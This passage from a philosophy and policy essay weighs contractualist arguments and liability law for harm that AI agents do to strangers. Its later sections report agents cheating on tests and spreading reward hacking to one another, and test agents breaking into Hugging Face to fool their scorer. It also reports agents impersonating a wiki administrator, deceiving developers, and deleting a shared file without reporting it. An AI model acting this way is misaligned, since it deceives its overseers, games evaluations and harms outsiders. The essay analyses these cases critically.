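An ex ante contractualist can ask for compensation even though Jeb's tiny risk was too weak a complaint to stop the flights. *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (Cai 2022) argues that people can reject a rule that exposes them to more risk than the benefit requires. Inspecting aircraft makes an injury less likely, and compensation leaves the injured person less badly off. If we can easily provide both, a rule that omits either gives Jeb worse prospects than he needs to have. The same reasoning favoured CAREFUL over FAST when the check was only a small burden.

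Cai concludes that nobody may impose such a risk without a guarantee that victims will receive enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable level. Everyone who benefits from the risk shares the duty to pay, which Cai takes as an argument for social insurance.

### Fifty cents each, or half a million dollars

Endörfer agrees that we need something like Cai's principle, but argues that ex ante contractualists can't support it. In his example, the debris costs Jeb his left arm, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. He takes the meaning of "fully" from Robert Nozick: the payment leaves Jeb no worse off than he would have been without the accident. About ten of the ten million people at risk will suffer such an injury, and the airlines could pay compensation in two ways:

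| Scheme | Everyone at risk receives | Each victim also receives | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the victims | Nothing | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Pay everyone beforehand | $0.50 | Nothing | $5 million |

A one in a million chance of $500,000 has an expected value of $0.50, so both schemes have the same expected payment for each person. Someone who looks only at expected payments has no reason to prefer the scheme that pays victims. If the airlines raised the payment for everyone to $1, that person would have to prefer the scheme that pays everyone, and Jeb would get $1 for the harm to his arm. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

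Jeb may not need compensation, because we would owe him help anyway. Kumar accepts a general duty to aid one another when doing so burdens us little. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty ends once we have stopped Jeb's bleeding and driven him to hospital, we leave him without a prosthesis or his lost income, although we could easily pay for both. If the duty covers help worth $500,000, ex post contractualists can also rely on it to permit air travel, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less.

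Ex ante contractualists need not worry much if their opponents also reach a sensible answer, but they still have to explain why the duty to aid is so generous. If they judge that duty by how it improves people's prospects, it is worth $0.50 to each person at risk, and a payment of $0.50 could replace it. The reply that appeals to aid works only if we judge the duty by Jeb's situation after the accident, as ex post contractualists do.

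Cai also argues that guaranteed compensation would spare people the fear of being harmed and not compensated. Endörfer seems right to reply that we all live with tiny risks without being overwhelmed by fear, and that a slightly larger payment could make up for any worry that remained.

### Why people would choose the insurance

A better reply is that people are risk-averse. Many insure their homes even though the premiums exceed what they can expect to get back, and they would probably rather have the promise of $500,000 than $0.50 in cash. Endörfer answers that a large enough cash payment, such as $10,000, would still persuade them to give up the promise.

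Paying $10,000 to ten million people would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million, so the passengers who fund the scheme could object. Endörfer replies that contractualists are not allowed to add up the passengers' objections, and that each passenger's share of the extra cost might be small. With his figures the share would not be small, because each passenger would pay $1,000 instead of five cents if 100 million of them shared the bill. The airlines could probably offer much less than $10,000, though, because few people would demand that much to give up insurance against a one in a million risk.

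A stronger answer to Endörfer works for any cash payment of $0.50 or more. Each person could exchange $0.50 of a $10,000 payment for a promise of $500,000 if they are harmed. Everyone under the flight path then gets $9,999.50, any victim gets another $500,000, and the expected cost is still $100 billion. Anyone even slightly risk-averse would prefer this. A scheme that gives victims nothing extra therefore leaves people with worse prospects than the same money could have bought them, so under the ex ante Pareto principle, the airlines should pay the victims in full.

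Endörfer also considers combining the two kinds of payment. He says that a risk-neutral person would be just as happy with $1 in cash as with $0.50 and the promise. That is true of someone who cares only about expected dollars, but Frick's method compares expected well-being. A dollar does more for a farmer who has just lost an arm and part of his livelihood than for a neighbour who has lost nothing, so the scheme that pays victims does more for people's well-being, even though the two schemes are worth the same in dollars.

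This answers much of the callousness objection, but not all of it. If finding victims and checking their claims cost more than the promise was worth to people, the ex ante view would again favour a small cheque for everyone. Its reason for paying Jeb $500,000 is also slightly odd. He gets the money because he would have wanted this insurance beforehand, whereas most of us would say he should get it because he has lost an arm.

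### Harms that money can and cannot repair

Compensation makes an even bigger difference to the ex post view, which seemed to forbid flying altogether. If Jeb receives full compensation, the people who would lose the chance to travel have the strongest complaint, so ex post contractualists can permit the flights. Endörfer concludes that the ex post view is far less prohibitive than its critics assume. The two views therefore have similar implications where money can repair the harm.

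This is also true of some errands. Suppose agents' mistakes send ten people's disability payments to the wrong address each year, and each person loses $5,000. Full compensation would cost $50,000 a year, or half a cent for each of the ten million principals, and neither view would then forbid FAST. The basic ex post view requires almost the full amount. A principal loses only 0.001 a year under NO RISK, so compensation may leave a victim worse off by no more than 0.001, which is worth about three days on the scale where 10 stands for eighty years in full health.

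Compensating victims doesn't make everything permissible. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five rounds into a six-chambered gun, aims it at people's legs, pulls the trigger once and compensates anyone who is hit. Both ex ante and ex post contractualists can reject this because of the kind of conduct it is, even if the victims end up no worse off. A developer that skipped a free check and paid the victims instead would be a little like the gunman, which is a good reason to keep Kumar's requirement of due care alongside compensation.

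Compensation can also be so expensive that the people who would have to pay it have a serious complaint of their own. Suppose that the shared fault, with its 1 in 1,000 chance each year of harming 10,000 people, injures them instead of killing them. At $500,000 each, they would be owed $5 billion, or $500 from each principal. The cost averages only $0.50 per principal a year, but the whole bill arrives at once. A developer that hadn't saved for it or bought insurance might go bankrupt and leave the victims with nothing.

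Death is the hardest case because no payment can make a dead person as well off as before. Endörfer accepts that ex post contractualists must then fall back on comparing harms of similar seriousness. They can allow an ambulance to speed in an emergency, but they can't allow it to run red lights to deliver cold medicine. He suggests that perhaps we should not route flights over homes, or set speed limits that are almost certain to kill someone. An address change is usually more like the cold medicine than the emergency. FAST and CAREFUL therefore remain forbidden on the basic ex post view, however much the developers are willing to pay.

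Death also undermines the best ex ante argument for paying victims. That argument relied on money doing more good after an accident than before it, but money does nothing for the well-being of someone who has died. Unless people want to provide for their families, they would do better to take the $0.50 while they can spend it. The victim's children are third parties too, and money can replace some of what they lose, such as a parent's income, but paying them doesn't answer the complaint of the person who died.

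*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* similarly argues that compensation can correct an unfair risk if the harm is reversible, but necessarily fails if the harm is irreversible, in which case society has a collective responsibility to regulate the risk fairly beforehand. In the errand example, this makes the check much more important than any payment afterwards.

### Who should pay for an agent's mistake?

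Kumar, Cai and Endörfer were not writing about AI agents, so applying their arguments to errands is an extension. Suppose a late ambulance leaves people injured instead of dead, and ten victims a year each need $500,000. The principals, the developers or a common fund could pay.

Making each principal pay for their own agent's accidents would be harsh. Each year, about one principal in a million would have the bad luck to owe $500,000 for an errand no different from anyone else's. Few could afford it, so many victims would get nothing.

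Developers are better placed to pay than users. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) cites the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Users may be unable to detect a dangerous defect in an agent, or to fix one they detect. But developers may resist liability for risks they can't estimate without knowing how customers will use their agents. Developers and customers can divide this risk by contract, which may determine who eventually bears the cost but doesn't help a harmed stranger who needs compensation now.

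A common fund fits Cai's principle best because everyone who benefits would contribute. The $5 million would cost each principal $0.50 a year, or about $0.56 if one million of the ten million people had no agent and paid nothing. But a flat charge would give developers no financial reason to prevent accidents, so the fund should charge more to those whose agents cause more accidents.

A fund need not free careless companies from accountability, either. Seidenberg (2026) argues in *Accountability Without Damages* that social insurance and accident law can work together, although existing theories treat them as alternatives. When insurance covers the financial loss, victims can still hold wrongdoers to account but have less to demand from them. Someone injured by an AI agent's errand could take the fund's money and still require the developer to explain what went wrong and correct it.

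### Could the victim find the agent?

To claim against a developer, a victim has to know whose agent caused the accident. The injured person may learn only that somebody's software changed an entry. Riedl and Desai describe a "disclosure problem" when people deal with an agent without knowing whom it acts for. They want agents to disclose this, partly so that liability falls on the right party in a dispute. But they are writing about online commerce, where the other party at least knows that a transaction is taking place. If an agent changes someone's address in a register, that person may never know that an agent was involved.

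*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes registering every agent under one or more identified legal persons. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) also calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, because ordinary monitoring and enforcement might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

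Identifying the agent still might not be enough to establish who caused the harm. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that this is hard because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all help to shape what an agent does. The operator of the address register could make it easier by storing the name of a responsible company with every change. A common fund could pay the victim knowing only that some agent's change had delayed the ambulance, but it would later need the company's name to decide how much to charge each developer.

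### Accident law and the careful developer

When an employee injures a stranger in the course of work, the employer usually has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. This rule is called vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*. If it also covered AI agents, injured strangers could claim against whoever put the agent to work, and they would not have to prove that this person had been careless.

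An AI agent is not a legal person. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system cannot itself be liable for anything. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. An organisation can also owe a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI system it uses causes the harm it had a duty to prevent, the organisation is likely to be liable even if using the AI was not negligent.

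American scholars disagree about how far the comparison with employees goes. Gabison and Xian assume that a principal can exercise enough control over an AI agent to be vicariously liable, and add that principals may be liable for negligently selecting or supervising one. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares an agent that drifts away from its task to an employee on a "frolic", the traditional term for leaving the employer's business to pursue one's own. Employers are generally not liable for frolics, but the errand agent makes its mistake while doing exactly what its principal asked, so the comparison would favour the injured stranger if courts accepted it.

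Without vicarious liability, a victim must usually prove negligence, meaning that somebody's failure to take reasonable care caused foreseeable harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing accident law to handle. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, quotes the UKJT's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Wrong addresses are foreseeable under FAST.

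Negligence law nevertheless gives victims less than Kumar wanted. He asked for due care and compensation, but a victim who sues for negligence gets compensation only if somebody failed to take due care. If a developer adopts CAREFUL and about one person a year is still injured, the developer can reply that it took every reasonable precaution. As developers become more careful, fewer of their remaining victims can recover anything. The victims who can't recover matter most for a theory of loyal agents, because they are injured even when the agent and its developer have done nearly everything right.

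Proving who caused the harm can also be hard. When several parties have each breached a duty, English courts sometimes relax the usual test and accept proof that each "materially contributed" to a single harm. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why this shouldn't apply to AI. It could help someone harmed because one company's agent deleted the correct address and another's restored an old one, but not someone who knew only that one of ten companies' agents had made the change.

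### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers have mostly made it harder for companies to avoid liability by blaming an AI system. California's AB 316 became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) explains that a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by saying that the AI caused the injury on its own. The company can still dispute what caused the harm or whether it was foreseeable. An analysis for the California Legislature gives the example of a pedestrian injured when a navigation AI "decides" to accelerate. The pedestrian wins by showing flaws in the AI's design or testing. A stranger injured by a well-designed and well-tested agent would still have no claim of this kind.

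The European Union has gone further, requiring member states to adopt a new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026 that treats software and AI systems as products. According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, a manufacturer will be liable for damage from a defective product even if nobody can prove that it was at fault. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, and it isn't clear that one fatal mistake among a billion correct changes would make an agent defective. Britain's equivalent rules typically cover AI only when it is part of a physical product, though the Law Commission is reviewing them, according to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) from the technology lawyers' society SCL.

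*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, considers the question most directly. In it, a working group of lawyers asks who should bear the loss if an agent acts unexpectedly despite its safeguards. The paper makes no specific policy recommendations, but Solicitors Journal reports that it discusses strict liability, under which whoever is responsible pays without proof of fault. Supporters think this would give victims certainty, while critics worry that it would discourage people from using agents and treat careful developers like careless ones. The second criticism is weaker if careful developers have fewer accidents and therefore pay less.

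Some proposals would instead reduce companies' liability. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an approach in which companies receive immunity from liability in return for outside audits and greater openness. That might lead companies to develop AI more carefully, but victims would go uncompensated unless somebody else paid them.

Courts have decided little so far. Solicitors Journal found no case directly about liability for an agentic AI system, although earlier decisions point towards holding the people and companies behind the software responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also describe California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents. The state alleges that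 OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case could show what precautions courts expect developers to take, but it won't settle what a developer who took them owes to strangers who are harmed anyway.

New Zealand's compulsory accident insurance is already much closer to Cai's principle. It covers personal injuries whether or not anyone was at fault. Under such a scheme, a person injured because an ambulance went to the wrong street would not have to identify the agent or prove that its developer had been careless.

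## What developers' rules and the record of deployed agents show

The ex ante argument for quick errands depends on the factual assumptions in the errand example, where nearly everyone had an agent and each stranger faced a small risk of known size. In late 2026, most people have no personal agent, and nobody knows how often other people's agents seriously harm strangers.

### Who has an agent?

The clearest figures are for Muse, a personal agent that Meta offers in the United States and Canada. Muse can browse the web, send emails and book travel, but people mostly use it for shopping. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than 10 million people set it up in the six weeks after its launch on 8 September, and that a quarter of them use it daily. The two countries have about 380 million inhabitants, so roughly one person in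 38 had set it up and one in 150 was using it daily.

OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, originally came only with a $100-a-month subscription. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI added them to its $20 plan in December and began offering them in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Counting users of Dots and smaller rivals would raise the share of people with agents, but probably not to a majority. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) reports that only 19 per cent of American adults used AI of any kind on at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8 per cent in March. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65 per cent had used a language model in the past week, but many of them may only have asked a chatbot a question.

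The share could rise quickly. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying the company is building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. That would still be only about an eighth of the world's population.

Muse is free for most users, so a developer could argue that people without an agent have turned down a benefit they could have had. This argument has some merit, because contractualists count people's opportunities as well as what they make of them. But Muse isn't available outside the United States and Canada, and its users' agents can still email people in other countries. Even where it is available, getting the full benefit means giving software access to your email and payment accounts, which some people have good reason to refuse.

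Agents can affect outsiders without causing an accident. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that helps its principal rearrange shifts at a volunteer event. The other volunteers benefit if the event runs smoothly, although some may end up with a shift they didn't want. In another example, the agent watches several websites for a suitable flat, which lowers the chances of someone searching by hand for the same kind of flat. In Frick's terms, the flat search is a competitive case from the start.

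Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. If businesses recover the fee by raising prices for everybody, people without agents will help pay for other people's convenience.

### When only one person in forty has an agent

Suppose that 250,000 of the ten million people in the errand example have agents, a share close to Muse's, and that the danger falls in proportion. FAST would then kill about one person every four years, and each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 40 million. The 9,750,000 people without agents would bear that risk and gain nothing, so the ex ante Pareto principle would no longer support FAST.

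Frick's comparison of individual complaints would still permit FAST. A person without an agent has an expected loss of 0.00000025 a year under FAST, while a principal would lose nearly 0.001 under NO RISK, about 4,000 times as much. An ex post contractualist would still object to FAST, because there is a 22 per cent chance that somebody dies in a given year, and the worst-off person's complaint is 2.2 even after discounting for that chance.

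The effect on the check in CAREFUL is more worrying. The check would reduce each person's expected loss by 0.000000225, so Frick's method requires it only if each principal would lose less than twice that amount, or about two minutes of healthy life a year. A cost-benefit analyst would favor the check even at a loss of up to 0.000009 each, or about 38 minutes, because it would save 0.225 lives a year, worth 2.25 in total, and only 250,000 principals would share the burden.

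So a check that took ten minutes a year from each principal would save nearly four times as much healthy life as it took, but the developer could leave it out under Frick's method. When nine in ten people had agents, his method was more protective than cost-benefit analysis. At roughly the present level of access, it requires about a twentieth as much care, because it ignores how many people share the weaker complaint.

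Frick could again count the loss of life as a separate reason, but if he needs that exception for an ordinary safety precaution, it is much harder to regard as an exception.

### What safety tests can measure

These calculations use an invented death rate, and current tests can't supply a real one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough; the one for Claude Opus 5.5, also 4.1 per cent, has an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

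An agent that tampers with the program that scores its work usually harms its principal, who gets bad work with a good score, rather than an outsider. But in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, a user asked the agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The deletion gave the user the space but harmed the other team. Gray Swan's overall rate combines both kinds of case, so it doesn't measure how often outsiders are harmed or how badly.

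The tests are also far too small to detect the dangers in the errand example. If each agent changes 100 records a year, FAST causes one death per 100 million changes. When a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, so 300 perfect runs show only that an agent probably fails less than 1 per cent of the time. To show that its death rate is no higher than the one assumed for FAST, an agent would have to make about 300 million changes without killing anyone.

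Ten million agents would make that many changes in less than four months, so the developer could in principle learn the rate from agents already in use, provided it found out about any deaths they caused. But at the rate in the example, about three people would die in that time.

Ex ante contractualists can't treat an unmeasured risk as negligible. Suppose the developer is 99 per cent confident that its agents cause one death per 100 million changes, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the real figure is one per million. The expected rate is then about two per 100 million, so the 1 per cent chance doubles everybody's complaint and the delay that principals must accept for the check. Further testing can therefore be valuable even if it is unlikely to find anything wrong.

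Agents may also behave worse in groups than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated.

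The tasks in these experiments endangered no one, but errand agents that work on the same register might see traces of one another's work. If one agent skips the check and its change goes through, others may skip it too. A developer that tested each agent alone would then underestimate the risk to strangers, much as it would if it missed a fault that many agents share.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more directly whether agents act against outsiders. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cybersecurity exercises in which another AI system simulated the whole environment. The model attacked unauthorised targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, and it invented identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks, so the results show what the model will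 attempt without them, not how often it would cause harm in ordinary use. CyberScoop reports on another AISI study, in which newer and more capable models were no more likely to cheat than others. If so, we can't assume that more capable agents will be either safer or more dangerous for outsiders.

Lists of real incidents have a different weakness, in that they can miss harm caused by loyal agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and rates each by how far the agent exceeded its instructions and how much it concealed. An errand agent that sends an ambulance to the wrong address by doing what its user asked wouldn't qualify for the list.

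Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely. The collection probably misses harm to third parties most often, because users of sites such as GitHub and Hacker News are better placed to notice their own agent deleting their files than strangers are to notice harm from someone else's agent.

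### Two incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to deceive the program that scored the test, and METR thinks they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

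Hugging Face bore the harm and had nothing to gain from what the agents were trying to do. According to Faisal, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were involved. The agents weren't serving OpenAI's wishes either, since a company tests a model to learn how capable it is, and a model that fools the scorer defeats that purpose.

The incident therefore isn't an example of harm by loyal agents, but it still matters to the ex ante argument because a person's prospects include every way other people's agents might harm them. If a developer defends a policy by telling strangers that their risk is one in a million, that figure has to include the risk from disloyal agents as well as from honest mistakes.

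One could try to justify the testing itself the way James justifies ambulances. Companies such as Hugging Face benefit if developers discover dangerous abilities before releasing a model, so testing may be a good prospect for them despite some risk. That argument would justify well-contained tests but not weak containment, just as the exemption for ambulances doesn't excuse a driver who looks away from the road.

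The second case had a much smaller victim, an old German-language wiki. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over the wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. In May they made some edits while impersonating one of the site's administrators. The public learned of this only around the beginning of September, though Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for many months.

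The people who ran the wiki were harmed, though they had nothing to do with the agents' tasks. OpenAI had not authorised the agents to take over somebody else's website, so this too was a failure of control. But the delay raises a moral question that would also arise with loyal agents. Someone who knows that an agent has been altering their records or using their name can correct the damage and warn others. A principle that let developers keep quiet for months would worsen everyone's prospects only to spare developers some embarrassment. Both ex ante and ex post contractualists can reject it.

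Neither incident is a good basis for estimating how risky personal agents are. In both, the agents were working for their developer, and the Hugging Face attack came out of a hacking test, which is not a typical task. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) mentions an AISI report in which agents went beyond the limits of the exercise in 19 of 122 test cases, sometimes by trying to deceive real people. That rate looks high, but the tasks were unusual. The incidents do show that people can be exposed to an agent's actions without being its user, its customer or even a participant in the same market.

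### What Anthropic asks Claude to weigh

Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude (Askell et al.) in training, so the document indicates how one developer wants its agents to treat outsiders. The constitution doesn't discuss the dispute between ex ante and ex post contractualism, so reading it in those terms goes beyond the text.

Because Claude usually can't verify who is making a request, Anthropic asks it to consider which response would be best across everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to grant even if most senders have bad intentions. In the errand example, the principals all mean well, and the uncertainty is about which stranger an error will affect. But an agent could use the same method by considering all the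 address changes that agents like it will make in a year.

The constitution allows Claude to discount harms by their probability. Askell and colleagues also want it to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect. Considering the number of people affected separates their approach from Frick's, and it would give an agent a reason to make the ten-minute check even when only one person in forty has an agent.

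A few prohibitions on Claude are absolute, such as the one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. But even these depend on what Claude knows, because they apply only when it knows that it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. If the chance of contributing to a disaster is remote, Claude uses ordinary judgement.

Claude should consider whether a risk falls only on people who have accepted it, and should generally respect a user's choice to do something legal that endangers only the user. The factors that Askell and colleagues list don't separately include whether a person at risk also shares in the benefits, although Frick's defence of Vaccine 2 depends on this. Under those factors, Jeb and a frequent flyer would have the same standing if neither had consented to the risk of falling debris.

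On long tasks, Claude should avoid interrupting people needlessly but take special care before doing anything destructive, when asking a human is most likely to be worth the delay. For changes that are hard to undo, this resembles CAREFUL. But the human is usually the principal, who can confirm that the new address is correct without knowing that saving it will overwrite a neighbour's.

Askell and colleagues also recommend ways for Claude to think about fairness. It can imagine choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, and it should try to act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept. These tests can give different answers, as Scanlon argued against Harsanyi. Someone behind Harsanyi's version of the veil would choose FAST over NO RISK, but the victims of FAST might reasonably refuse it. The constitution leaves such conflicts to Claude's judgement.

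### Loyalty to users, and everyone else

Developers' contracts with their users offer outsiders even less. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026. None expressly accepted a duty of loyalty to the user. They mostly made the user bear the risk of relying on the product, through warnings and limits on the company's liability. Outsiders aren't parties to these contracts and get no promises from them.

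Several groups want to make loyalty an obligation. Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, propose that the companies that develop and deploy agents should owe users a legal duty of loyalty, at first in fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that might influence an agent, and could not steer users towards their own products against the users' interests. Unless the user agreed to more, they could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions. The agent would need the user's consent before taking some high-stakes actions.

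All four obligations protect the user. The proposal covers outsiders mainly as banks, hospitals and shops that deal with the agent, and would let them verify whom the agent represents, which company controls it and what it may do. That would help the organisation that runs an address register, but not the neighbour whose entry the agent overwrites.

Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that one faulty decision about a person's eligibility for public benefits could affect several connected programmes. They also want companies to report incidents that involve unauthorised actions, financial damage or a major and harmful departure from the user's instructions. But a stranger's death caused by an agent's errand might fit none of these categories, because the principal authorised the action and the agent carried it out as instructed. Adding a category for serious harm to anyone, whether or not the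 agent followed instructions, would close that gap and give developers some of the evidence that laboratory tests can't provide.

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, has a similar focus. Its article *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a triangle whose corners are the user, the agent together with the company that operates it, and third parties, meaning the businesses the user deals with. Another article, *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, gives the example of Bob, who asks an agent to find him a dishwasher. A loyal agent recommends the one that suits him best, and a disloyal one recommends a brand that pays the agent's developer a commission. Neither article sets out what an agent owes to people who aren't selling anything to its user.

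That omission is understandable, since these groups are trying to stop companies from exploiting their own customers. But if an agent must literally put its user's interests above all others, CAREFUL looks disloyal. The check takes up the user's time, and when most people have no agent, nearly all the safety it brings goes to strangers.

Greenwood gave an older OpenAI model a contract that listed its duties and tested it in 47 situations, mostly consumer purchases. An AI judge passed 33 of the 40 responses the model gave as a consumer's agent. The failures often involved refusing a request that the user had clearly authorised. An agent that paused an authorised errand to protect a stranger might also lose marks, unless the test explicitly allowed for it. Greenwood notes that his tests don't cover harm prevention or systemic effects.

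Three of the situations involve a law that protects an outsider. In one, a business has a 30-day returns policy, but the law gives customers 60 days, and a customer asks for a refund on day 31. The agent should grant the refund even though its principal would rather refuse. The model passed all three, which suggests that developers can make loyal agents respect limits that are written down. No statute specifies how long an agent should spend checking an ambulance register, though, so a limit of that kind would have to come from a standard of care.

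The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project pairs loyalty with reasonable care towards others. Contractualists have good reason to insist on both, because people without agents could reasonably reject a general permission for agents to favour their principals if it came with no duty to take easy precautions.

### Contractualist proposals for AI

*A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, applies contractualist ideas to AI more generally. They argue that it isn't enough for an AI system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither aim adequately addresses the need to justify the system's conduct to everyone it affects. People disagree deeply about values, so Gabriel and Keeling look for principles that a fair process would produce. On their account, a perfectly obedient errand agent could still be misaligned if its treatment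 of strangers rested on principles that no fair process would support.

Sydney Levine and colleagues argue in *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) that an AI system should act on agreements that the affected people would reach under the right conditions. Because working out such an agreement takes time and computing power, they propose that the system approximate it with simpler methods, chosen according to how much accuracy the situation needs. An errand agent might follow a fixed rule for most address changes and reason more carefully when a change would overwrite someone else's entry.

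Neither proposal requires a choice between the two ways of measuring complaints. A fair process could adopt a principle that discounts deaths by their probability, or one that doesn't. The agreement that Levine and colleagues want an AI system to approximate could also do either, depending on what the imagined bargainers know. If the agent imagines ten million people bargaining before anyone knows who will die, they may well agree to FAST. If it instead imagines that the ten people who will die already know this, those ten will refuse. A developer that used either proposal to train an errand agent would still have to decide which agreement the agent should try to approximate.
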